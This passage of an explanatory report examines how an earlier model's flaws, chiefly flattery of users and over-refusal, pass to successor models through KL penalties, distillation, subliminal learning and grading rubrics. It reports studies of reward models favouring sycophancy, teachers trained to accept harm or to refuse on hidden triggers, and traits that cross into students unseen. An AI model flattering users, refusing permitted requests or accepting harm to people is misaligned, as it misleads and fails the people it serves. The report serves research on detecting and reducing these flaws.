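| Tie each model to the one before, churn limit of 0.10 | 59% | 37% | 18% |
| Copy the "ideal" labels from the predecessor | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, each release closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the flaw fades slowly and is still at 12% after ten releases. In the second row, the starting point stays fixed, so the flaw doesn't fade any further.

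A fixed λ is an assumption. Jiang and colleagues instead tune it, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping whichever gives the churn they want. If the developer fixes the churn limit, λ rises as the gap narrows, so the flaw in the third row shrinks faster with each release and reaches the ideal 10% with the fourth.

In the last row, *p* comes from the predecessor and equals *g*, so averaging the two gives *g* for any value of λ. If the predecessor supplied only half of the supposedly correct labels, the first new model would flatter about 70% of the time instead of 59%.

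### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning there is no ideal *p* to copy, only a reward for each reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective for training on human feedback:

*maximize: average reward − β × KL divergence from a reference model*

The reward usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which replies people prefer. Its predictions contain errors, and a model trained on reward alone may learn to produce replies that score well only because of those errors. The penalty discourages this by reducing the reward as the model moves further from the reference, and a larger β makes the reduction greater.

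*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best model under this objective in a few lines. Take a single prompt and treat the probability of each reply as free to vary, as long as the probabilities add up to one. At the optimum, no small shift of probability from one reply to another can raise the objective, which requires

*reward − β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability) = the same constant for every reply*

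Rearranging gives

*new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)*

When there are only two kinds of reply, flawed and sound, the constant cancels out:

*new odds of a flawed reply = reference odds × exp(reward gap ÷ β)*

The reward gap is the flawed reply's reward minus the sound one's. Suppose the reference model gives the flawed reply 99 times out of 100, the reward gap is −0.2, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the 99-to-1 odds of the flawed reply by exp(−0.2/0.1), which lowers them to about 13.4 to 1. The new model still gives the flawed reply about 93% of the time, even though that reply correctly receives the lower reward.

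The same reward gap has a much larger effect when the reference model is less consistent. A flaw that starts at a rate of 50% drops to 12%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the change is proportional to *rate × (1 − rate)*, among other factors. That product is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so nearly universal habits are the hardest to train away, and nearly absent flaws are equally slow to appear.

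If the reward favors the flaw, the same numbers with the gap reversed raise the flaw's rate from 10% to 45% in one round. To find out how often rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. A strong penalty for departing from a less sycophantic reference model would protect users on those prompts but slow the correction on the others.

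Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting just enough from the reward to stop the trained model from agreeing with false claims more often than the reference does. Where this correction is needed, the trained model ends up with the same rate as the reference, so if the reference agrees with 80% of false claims, its successor would too. Lowering the rate below the reference's would take a larger deduction.

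### How strong the penalty is in practice

A β of 0.1 is high for recent work on tasks with checkable answers. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value, at which the 99% flaw would fall to 40% in one round. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 0.001 for the first stage of reinforcement learning, at which the flaw would almost disappear. These comparisons are rough because only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

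The formula also gives the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach. A model learns from the replies it produces, and when nearly all of them are flawed, it rarely has a sound one to learn from. DeepSeek sampled 16 replies to each question. With 99% of replies flawed, only about 15% of such groups would contain even one sound reply for the reward to reinforce.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 training steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends such resets because the penalty can otherwise come to dominate training and nearly halt progress. In the 99% example, resetting the reference after each full round would take the flaw from 93% to 64%, then 20%, then 3%. A fixed reference would leave it at 93% however long training continued. The resets gradually undo the penalty, since three rounds at β = 0.1 end at the same point as one round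 at β = 0.033.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a further reason for resets. They describe a case in which the starting model needs at most six tries, on average, to produce the best reply. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm can make that reply extremely rare while the average reward rises, and then take exponentially long to recover. A penalty for departing from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it must be weak for the model to improve much. Regular resets allow a strong penalty at every stage, and many small improvements add up to the best model. They built this worst case for a proof, but they expect the problem to occur in realistic training too.

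Resets help only if the reward favors the right behavior. If it favors flattery, the flattery rate that rose from 10% to 45% in the first round would reach 86% after a second round and 98% after a third.

### When the reference carries the predecessor's flaw

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reference model is often the candidate's own checkpoint (a saved copy) from the end of supervised fine-tuning, rather than the deployed predecessor. A penalty for departing from that checkpoint limits how far reinforcement learning can change the candidate. If the developer built the checkpoint from a new base model and replies written by people, the predecessor played no part, and any flaw that survives must have another source.

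The result does carry over if the developer continues training the deployed model and uses it as the reference. *ARMOR* (2026) studies a similar setup, where the reference is the best model so far, and finds that the usual penalty isn't enough to keep training both stable and improving. The penalty discourages replies that the reference would rarely give, but it doesn't discourage dropping replies that the reference often gave. A model can therefore narrow to a few of the reference's habits with little penalty.

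As a result, the penalty for removing a common flaw is larger than the penalty for making it universal. Suppose the reference model flatters 80% of the time. A new model that always flatters has a KL divergence of 0.22 from it, while one that never flatters has a divergence of 1.61, so its penalty is about seven times as large.

The predecessor can also affect the reference indirectly, by writing replies for supervised fine-tuning. Suppose it wrote half of the training replies about bad business plans and flattered in 80% of them, while people wrote the other half and flattered in 10%. A checkpoint that learned this mixture would flatter 45% of the time. With a reward gap of −0.2 and β = 0.1, reinforcement learning would lower that to 10%. If people wrote all the replies, the final rate would be 1.5%. The predecessor's replies would therefore add 8.5 points to the final rate, compared with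 35 points at the checkpoint, because flattering replies earned less reward.

### Copying the old model only where it was right

The selective training method of Cormier and colleagues, which later work calls the anchor method, uses these targets:

*where the old model was right: α × old prediction + (1 − α) × correct label*

*where the old model was wrong: η × correct label*

Both α and η lie between 0 and 1. A larger α reduces churn but makes the new model less responsive to good changes. An η below 1 weakens training on the old model's mistakes, so even this method can somewhat slow their correction.

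The anchor method passes on far less of the predecessor's flattery than plain distillation does. If the training labels reflect the ideal rate of 10%, then with α = 0.7 and η = 1 the new model flatters about 9% of the time. Lowering η to 0.5 raises this to 16%. Plain distillation with the same weight of 0.7 on the predecessor gives 59%.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless found that plain distillation reduced churn more than the anchor method did. They trained a first model on 1,000 examples and a second on 2,000, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For each method, they recorded the lowest churn it achieved while remaining at least as accurate as a new model trained from scratch. Distillation had lower churn on all 24 datasets in the main results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, churn was 52% with training from scratch, 46% with the anchor method and 29% with distillation.

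Part of the explanation is that the anchor method ignores how confident the predecessor was. Suppose 60% of a set of uncertain cases are labeled "yes" and 40% "no", and the predecessor correctly gives "yes" a 60% probability. Distillation keeps that prediction. With α = η = 1, the anchor method copies the predecessor's 60–40 split on the cases labeled "yes", but treats the predecessor as wrong on those labeled "no" and trains fully toward "no". The average target for "yes" is then 0.6 × 60%, or 36%, so the new model favors "no", the less common label. A predecessor's probabilities also vary less from case to case than individual labels do, which can make them easier to learn from.

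But distillation's low churn in these tests comes partly from keeping old mistakes. When there are two possible answers and accuracy is equal, lower churn reduces negative and positive flips by the same amount. On a dataset about whether electricity prices will rise or fall, churn was 18.2% with the anchor method and 9.0% with distillation. If both methods produced equally accurate models, distillation's rate of new errors was 4.6 percentage points lower than the anchor method's, and its rate of corrected old errors was also 4.6 points lower.

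That may be a reasonable trade when the mistakes are scattered and equally serious, as they might be in a model trained on 1,000 examples. Flattery is a consistent habit, and keeping it for the sake of steadier answers elsewhere could do more harm than good. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, describe a general tradeoff in which matching the old model too closely hinders learning from new data. Their method keeps both models and, in its simplest form, uses the new model's answer only when that model is more confident. They prove that this doesn't reduce accuracy if each model's confidence matches how often it is right. A predecessor that is confidently wrong would violate that condition, and the method would keep its wrong answers wherever the new model wasn't more confident.

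Selective copying looks better when the measure is negative flips instead of churn. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models by copying the earlier model only where it appeared to do better. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on four sets of human or AI preferences, using two training methods. The fine-tuned checkpoint served as the earlier model. Their method produced fewer negative flips than plain distillation in all eight combinations, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The largest difference was on a Chinese dataset about responsibility and safety, where one training method gave 54% negative flips with no constraint, 42% with distillation and 28% with selective copying.

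For open-ended text, however, someone or something has to judge where the earlier model did better. One of FlipGuard's two versions uses a reward model for this. If the reward model gives agreement higher scores, as Shapira and colleagues found on a substantial minority of their prompts, FlipGuard can mistake a correction for a negative flip. It would then pull the new model back toward flattery in cases where it had stopped flattering.

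### What staying close protects

The best argument for staying close to the old model is that training on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on each task, using dozens of settings, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old skills. Even small gains in mathematics from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

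KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It explained 71% of the variation among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment where measurement was more precise. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether staying close to the original model itself reduced forgetting. In the image experiment, they calculated which perfectly accurate set of labels would move the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They don't know why larger shifts disrupt old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

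Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty. Their models stayed close to the starting model because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies, while supervised fine-tuning can pull it toward replies it would never have written. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when every reply is either right or wrong, reinforcement learning arrives at the model closest to the starting one among those that always reply correctly.

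This kind of closeness need not preserve a flaw that lowers the reward. If flattering replies earn nothing and honest ones earn full reward, then among the models that always earn full reward, the one closest to the predecessor never flatters, although its honest replies may still resemble the predecessor's in style. But a model trained only on mathematics would probably keep old habits that the reward ignores, such as flattery when giving business advice, for the same reason that it keeps its old skills. The six benchmarks could not detect this flattery, because none measures undeserved praise.

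An explicit penalty for departing from the old model also seems to reduce forgetting while somewhat limiting gains in the new skill. *APO* (2025) compares training with and without this penalty for a model that reasons about images. With the penalty, the model consistently did better on general benchmarks but did worse on a visual mathematics test for most of training.

### Whether developers still use a KL penalty

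Recent papers differ on how common the penalty is and whether to keep it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls it "ubiquitous" in reinforcement learning for language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes removing it as common practice and reports that doing so caused neither instability nor excessive optimization of the reward. *Scaling Up RL* acknowledges the arguments for removal but retains the penalty because it makes long training runs more stable and keeps the model's replies varied.

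*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths and that mathematics may need only a weak penalty or none, which suggests why practice might vary. Mathematical answers can be checked, so the model is less likely to exploit errors in the reward. Open-ended advice cannot be checked in the same way, so developers have more reason to keep the penalty there. Its removal from mathematical training is therefore weak evidence that developers have also dropped it for conversations where flattery occurs.

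## How training on an earlier model's outputs passes on its flaws

Even without a KL penalty, a developer can pull the candidate toward an older model by training it on that model's outputs. When a flaw is visible in the training text, the mixture formula from the previous section gives a first estimate of how often the candidate will show it, somewhere between the older model's rate and the rate in the rest of the data. Experimental results have differed from this estimate in both directions. Some models trained this way have picked up tendencies that no reader could find in the text, and others have turned out better than the older model.

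### Three ways to train on a teacher

In the simplest method, the developer collects the teacher's replies and fine-tunes the student to produce the same words. This needs no access to the teacher's inner workings, and people can read the replies before training and throw out the bad ones.

A new model can also be trained on its predecessor's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The new model learns to match these probabilities, which hold much more information than the finished text. Suppose the predecessor has a 2% chance of opening any reply with "Sorry". If it answers 100 prompts once each, only about two replies will open that way, but its probabilities will show the 2% chance on all 100 prompts.

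In on-policy distillation, the student writes the replies and the teacher scores them. The score reflects how likely the teacher would have been to write each token, and training moves the student toward tokens that the teacher finds likely. A common version minimizes the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it works like the penalty in reinforcement learning with no reward to oppose it. Perfect training would produce a copy of the teacher, even though none of the teacher's own text enters the training data. (Asking an old model to grade replies for quality is a different practice, which the next section covers.)

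### The goblin habit in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit that grew over several releases. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. The word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT 175% more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more often. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

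With GPT-5.4, the creatures became common enough to prompt another investigation. They clustered in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI compared replies the model wrote for the same tasks during reinforcement learning, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies without them. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

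Reusing the model's outputs gave its habit of mentioning goblins another way to spread. Some replies from reinforcement learning, along with their verbal tics, become examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and it removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to reduce the mentions.

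The habit therefore passed from one version to the next, and the fix came too late to stop it because the next model had already started training. It is unknown how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from old replies, and the faulty reward may also have been active during part of its training. The reward is probably why the habit kept growing, since a model that only imitates a mixture of sources should show the habit less often than the source that shows it most.

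The case is not evidence against continuity targets. OpenAI mentions no score for resemblance to the previous model, and a comparison with earlier usage first exposed the habit by showing a 175% rise.

### Attitudes that pass through correct answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a student model can pick up a teacher model's attitude from text that never expresses it. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 22 short scenarios. One version learned to accept harm to people, and the other learned to avoid it.

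They measured the difference with ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent has to choose between achieving its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The harm-accepting version avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios, the original model in 50.6% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. The models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning were almost the same.

All the versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, and only to questions that every version had answered correctly at least once. The resulting text contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Tang and Yen fine-tuned smaller student models on each teacher's answers and gave them the ManagerBench test. The table shows how often two of these students avoided harm.

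| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap between the two trained teachers' students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |

The two trained teachers differed by 31.4 points, so most of that difference reached the students through correct answers to questions unrelated to harm. Other students learned from the original teacher, the same model without the planted attitude, which provides a baseline that most studies of inheritance lack. Compared with those students, the harm-accepting teacher's two students scored about 15 and 17 points lower on harm avoidance.

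Tang and Yen then looked for which parts of the training text passed on the attitude. Given the same preceding text, the two teachers would choose different next tokens at about 2% of positions. Many of these positions held ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap fell to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B's gap and slightly widened Granite's. The method left much of the gap in place, and it needs a second version of the teacher for comparison, which a developer worried about an unknown flaw may not have.

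Paraphrasing did not remove the attitude either. Three smaller models each rewrote the answers, and in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. The rewriters also influenced the students. When Ministral-8B rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5-7B became less inclined to avoid harm, whichever teacher wrote the originals.

The attitude also passed to the students through on-policy distillation, in which the students wrote their own answers to 6,943 questions and the teachers only scored them. The gaps were 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. These are smaller than the gaps from training on text, but the questions and training settings also differed, so the comparison does not establish that on-policy distillation is safer.

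The effect was much weaker with teachers built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a French model. One student showed the same pattern with smaller differences, while Granite's harm avoidance hardly depended on its teacher. The two Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points, not much less than the Qwen pair, so a smaller contrast between teachers explains little of the weaker effect. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. They also found no consistent difference in how often students complied with harmful requests, but the teachers had barely differed on that, so the students had little difference to inherit.

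### What later safety training leaves in place

Developers usually train a model further after distillation, which may reduce what it inherited. Tang and Yen trained the students on general safety examples using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies. The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 28.1% of the time before this training and 65.5% after. The original teacher's student reached 72.5% after the same training, 7 points higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures after training were 39.3% and 52.1%, and the gap shrank only from about 15 points to 13.

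After the extra training, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student was safer than the original teacher's student had been before it, but still less safe than it could have been. A developer that measured only the improvement would have had no reason to suspect the teacher. The choice of safety training mattered even more than the teacher. Fine-tuning on safe replies, without the worse ones for contrast, reduced harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students.

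### Why students share their teachers' mistakes

Ordinary mistakes also pass to students, and by one measure more readily than correct answers do. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 small models on images, sounds and text. In the main experiments, each student had the same design and starting weights as its teacher, so it could have become an exact copy. They also trained comparison models without the teacher, then measured how much more often the student's outputs matched the teacher's than the best comparison model's did, separately for cases where the teacher was right and cases where it was wrong.

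When the teacher had more than a marginal influence, the students' agreement with it typically rose more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. In one experiment on small photographs, with teachers that were right about 64% of the time, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on wrong answers and by far less on right answers. With another set of teachers, agreement on wrong answers rose by only 0.2 points. Those teachers had learned their training images almost perfectly, so their students had hardly any mistakes to learn from, whereas the first set had got about 16% of their training images wrong.

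This imbalance arises partly because models trained on the same data already agree on most of the answers they get right, so a teacher can't raise that agreement much. Even so, the finding means that what the student learns from the teacher, beyond what it would have learned from the data anyway, is largely the teacher's particular mistakes.

In the same experiment, the students' accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 64.0% for an independently trained model. The students made about as many mistakes as they would have made without the teacher, but more of their mistakes matched the teacher's. As with a churn limit, this matters most when the mistakes form a consistent habit, such as flattery, which a general accuracy score may not reveal.

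Mason-Williams and colleagues studied image classifiers, sound classifiers and tiny text models, not chat assistants, and in several settings the teacher had almost no influence. But they confirmed that students can copy a specific error planted in a teacher, and that the imbalance can grow with student size.

### Refusals that appear only in certain cases

Over-refusal usually depends on the prompt. The predecessor may answer nearly every question but refuse any that mentions dangerous household cleaners. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this pattern. They trained teacher models to refuse when a prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular number, and to answer normally otherwise. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Student models then learned from the teachers'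 output on 3,000 general questions or on lists of numbers, with no examples of the triggered refusal.

Students that learned from text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% for models with no such training. Students that learned from probabilities refused 20.47%. The highest rate was 85.5%, for a student the same size as its teacher and a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". If the teacher never refuses in the sampled text, a student that learns from that text has no refusals to copy, but the teacher's probabilities can still contain traces of the refusal.

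The students also never refused with the exact sentence that the teachers had learned, so a search for it would have missed every inherited refusal, even in the student that refused 85.5% of the time.

This is reassuring about rare, hidden behavior for developers that train on text. Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings only once and used two model families, so the exact rates are uncertain. Real over-refusal is also less hidden than their triggers. If the training prompts include questions about cleaners, the text will contain the predecessor's refusals, which the student can copy but reviewers can also find and remove.

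Broad knowledge behaved differently from triggered refusals. When the teachers had trained on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, their students' GPQA scores rose by about three points on average, even when the students learned only from lists of numbers. A broad property, which slightly affects everything the teacher writes, seems to pass on more easily than one that appears only in rare cases. A general habit of agreeing with users is probably a broad property too, but nobody has tested that with this experimental design.

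### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues used the term "subliminal learning" for the transfer of a trait through unrelated data. Xie and Hu (2026) describe one of the experiments in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. A teacher model with a preference for owls generated unrelated data, which the researchers filtered for proper formatting. A student model fine-tuned on the filtered data came to prefer owls too. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

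One hypothesis is that a model's internal links between words are partly accidental. In a given base model, a stronger preference for owls might also make certain numbers slightly more likely, and training a student with the same base model on those numbers would strengthen its preference for owls. A different base model would have different accidental links, so the same numbers would not have this effect.

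In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on. The developer sets the add-on's size through a number called the rank. In one test, the student model mentioned wolves, before any training, in 8.9% of its replies to questions such as which animal it liked best. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 1.0% with a rank of 2, 50.4% with a rank of 32 and 10.3% with a rank of 512. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model.

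How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The student mentioned them 50.4% of the time with the same system prompt as in training, but only 12.9% of the time without any system prompt.

These results limit how far subliminal learning can explain flaws that persist between releases. If the candidate has a new base model, the predecessor's number lists should have no effect on it. The risk is greater when the candidate is an update of the same base model, though it may depend on how the developer fine-tunes it. The effect Tang and Yen found is harder to avoid because it crossed from one base model to another, perhaps because ordinary explanations carry more traces of a teacher's attitude than numbers do. But Tang and Yen's students were small add-ons to existing models, so it remains open whether the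 effect would occur if the whole model were trained.

### When students outperform their teachers

If students copied everything, AI models trained on other models' labels could never improve on them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that they often do. Working at OpenAI, they trained small models on correct answers, used those models to label new examples, and fine-tuned much larger models on the labels. They measured success with this formula:

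*performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)*

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, then the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier, typically recovered about half the gap between that teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's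 reward models, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap.

The students still copied some mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have agreed on some wrong answers. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it kept training on the flawed labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and advises against training too long on a weak teacher's labels.

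Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. The teachers' errors came from lack of ability, and Burns and colleagues suggest that such errors may be hard for a strong model to imitate. They also warn that a student could learn systematic errors that are easy to imitate. Flattery is one of these, because a candidate can learn to praise a bad business plan even if it understands business.

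A theoretical result makes the same point more exactly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn in a simple linear way and measure error as average squared distance from the truth. In the plainest case, the teacher's error splits into two parts:

*teacher's error = part the student can represent + part it cannot*

*student's error = part it can represent + the student's own unavoidable error*

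The student inherits all of the teachers' error that it can represent and none of the error that it can't. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. So the teachers' accuracy alone doesn't determine how much of their error the student will inherit. A modern chat model can easily represent flattery, so if the theory carries over to such models, they would filter out clumsy errors and keep the flattery.

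Random errors are also easier to overcome than systematic ones. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) compares how fast the teacher's and student's errors shrink as the amount of data grows. A well-designed student can always improve on a poorly tuned teacher's rate if the teacher's errors are mostly random, but only in some settings if they are mostly systematic.

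Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove that, for one class of models, a student trained to match a biased teacher directly keeps a fixed amount of error no matter how much data it gets. Their method avoids this by using the teacher to estimate the student's errors from examples with known answers, but such examples are scarce for open-ended advice.

### What researchers have tried since

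Later work has looked for ways to learn from a flawed teacher without copying all its errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate whether each of the teacher's labels is correct, based on the teacher's internal activity. It then uses these estimates to filter the labels. Each student becomes the teacher of a larger one, and the gains grow over the generations. The predictor would need examples labeled as flattering or honest before this method could be applied to sycophancy.

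*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that a strong student model gets worse when it directly copies a weaker one. Its method instead applies the difference between a better and a worse model to the student's own base model. In principle, a flaw that the better and worse models have to the same degree would cancel out. A developer might then pass on what the predecessor learned in its last round of training without its older habits, though that application is untested.

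In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which tested methods on two small Qwen models, two human researchers spent a week improving the best earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model.

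### When inheritance is likely and what filtering can remove

Sycophancy has most of the features that make a flaw likely to be passed on. It affects many replies, a student model can learn it easily, and its errors are all in the same direction. Whether over-refusal is passed on depends more on the developer's choice of prompts and training method. If the prompts avoid the affected topics, training on the earlier model's text will probably pass on little of it, while training on that model's output probabilities may pass on a good deal.

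According to Xie and Hu, when each model in a series learns only from text written by the one before, common patterns become more common, rare ones disappear, and eventually a single output remains. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. If a predecessor flatters 80% of the time, this would mean an 80% chance that its distant successors always flatter and a 20% chance that they never do. Keeping the share of model-written text low enough in each round of training prevents this loss of variety.

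Filtering the predecessor's text works best on a flaw that is easy to recognize and not too common. Suppose a filter catches 90% of flattering replies and wrongly discards 5% of honest ones. If the predecessor flattered in 10% of its replies about bad business plans, about 1% of the replies that pass the filter will flatter. If it flattered in 80%, about 30% of the replies that pass will flatter, and the filter will discard nearly three quarters of the data. The developer would then do better to get the replies from people or from a different model.

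A filter also removes only what it checks for. Tang and Yen's filter checked whether the answers were correct, so it did not remove the teachers' attitudes. Filtering text helps even less with the other two routes. A developer can drop every prompt on which the teacher refused, but the teacher's probabilities on the remaining prompts may still slightly favor refusing. On-policy distillation has no teacher-written text to filter.

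Developers can also repair the student afterwards. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, did this without the original training data. They trained small distilled models to prefer truthful or ethical answers while penalizing other changes in behavior. In models distilled from GPT-2, this improved measured ethical judgment by 5% to 9% and measured truthfulness by 2% to 5%, with little loss of general ability. These gains are modest, and the developer has to know which flaw to look for.

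A developer can most reliably find out what a predecessor has passed on by copying the design of the imprinting experiment. The developer trains two small student models on answers to the same questions, one on the predecessor's answers and the other on answers from a source without the suspected flaw, and tests both for the flaw. This costs far less than a second full training run, but the result for a small student may not hold for the candidate, since even students of similar size differed widely in what they inherited.

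## Rubrics and graders built on an earlier model

A candidate can learn a flaw from its predecessor's text, and it can also be rewarded for that flaw if the predecessor helped to set the score. Open-ended replies have no answer key, so developers often grade them with a rubric, which lists what a good reply should do. A judge, usually another language model, checks replies against the rubric or picks the better of two. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers cannot be verified. These include business advice and most conversations in which flattery does harm.

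### Where the old model's flaw enters the score

There are four ways to use an old model in grading. They are easy to confuse, partly because people use the word "anchor" for more than one of them.

| Arrangement | What the old model supplies | How its flattery could help a flattering candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria drawn from an old reply | The list of things that earn points | Praise in the old reply becomes a criterion |
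| A scale illustrated with old replies | The examples of each level | A flattering reply serves as the example of a high level |
| A win rate against one fixed model | The opponent | It gives no help unless the judge likes flattery |
| An old model as the judge | The verdicts | The judge takes flattery for quality, or favors replies like its own |

The effect of an illustrated scale depends on where the developer places the example. If the predecessor's praise for the soup bar illustrates level 5 out of 5, a grader looking for similar replies will mark down a reply with honest arithmetic. If the same praise illustrates level 2, with a note that it ignores the rent, the scale discourages flattery.

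Using the old model as a judge also differs from on-policy distillation, because a judge rates quality and can give a high score to a reply it would never have written.

### The soup bar replies under two rubrics

Suppose a developer shows a language model the predecessor's flattering reply about the soup bar and asks it to list what makes the reply good. Someone who has not seen the reply then writes a second rubric from the developer's published rules, which tell its models to be honest, to raise serious problems the user may have missed, and to be respectful. Each criterion is worth one point.

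| Criterion | Flattering reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Rubric drawn from the old reply** | | |
| Affirms the user's idea | 1 | 0 |
| Praises the user's courage | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests names for the shop | 1 | 0 |
| Is clear and friendly | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1 |
| **Rubric written from the published rules** | | |
| Points out that expected sales do not cover the rent | 0 | 1 |
| Gives correct figures for the shortfall | 0 | 1 |
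| Gives advice that fits the figures | 0 | 1 |
| Treats the user with respect | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

The rubric drawn from the old reply requires praise that the task does not, and it gives no credit for arithmetic because the old reply contained none. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls the first defect unfairness and the second incompleteness. Deleting the three bad criteria would fix only the unfairness. Both replies would then score one out of one, because the rubric would still give no credit for arithmetic.

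### A win rate against one fixed model

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge picks the candidate's reply over a comparison model's, with ties counting as half. A perfect copy of the comparison model would score 50%, and a candidate can only score higher by being different, so a win rate doesn't reward resemblance in itself.

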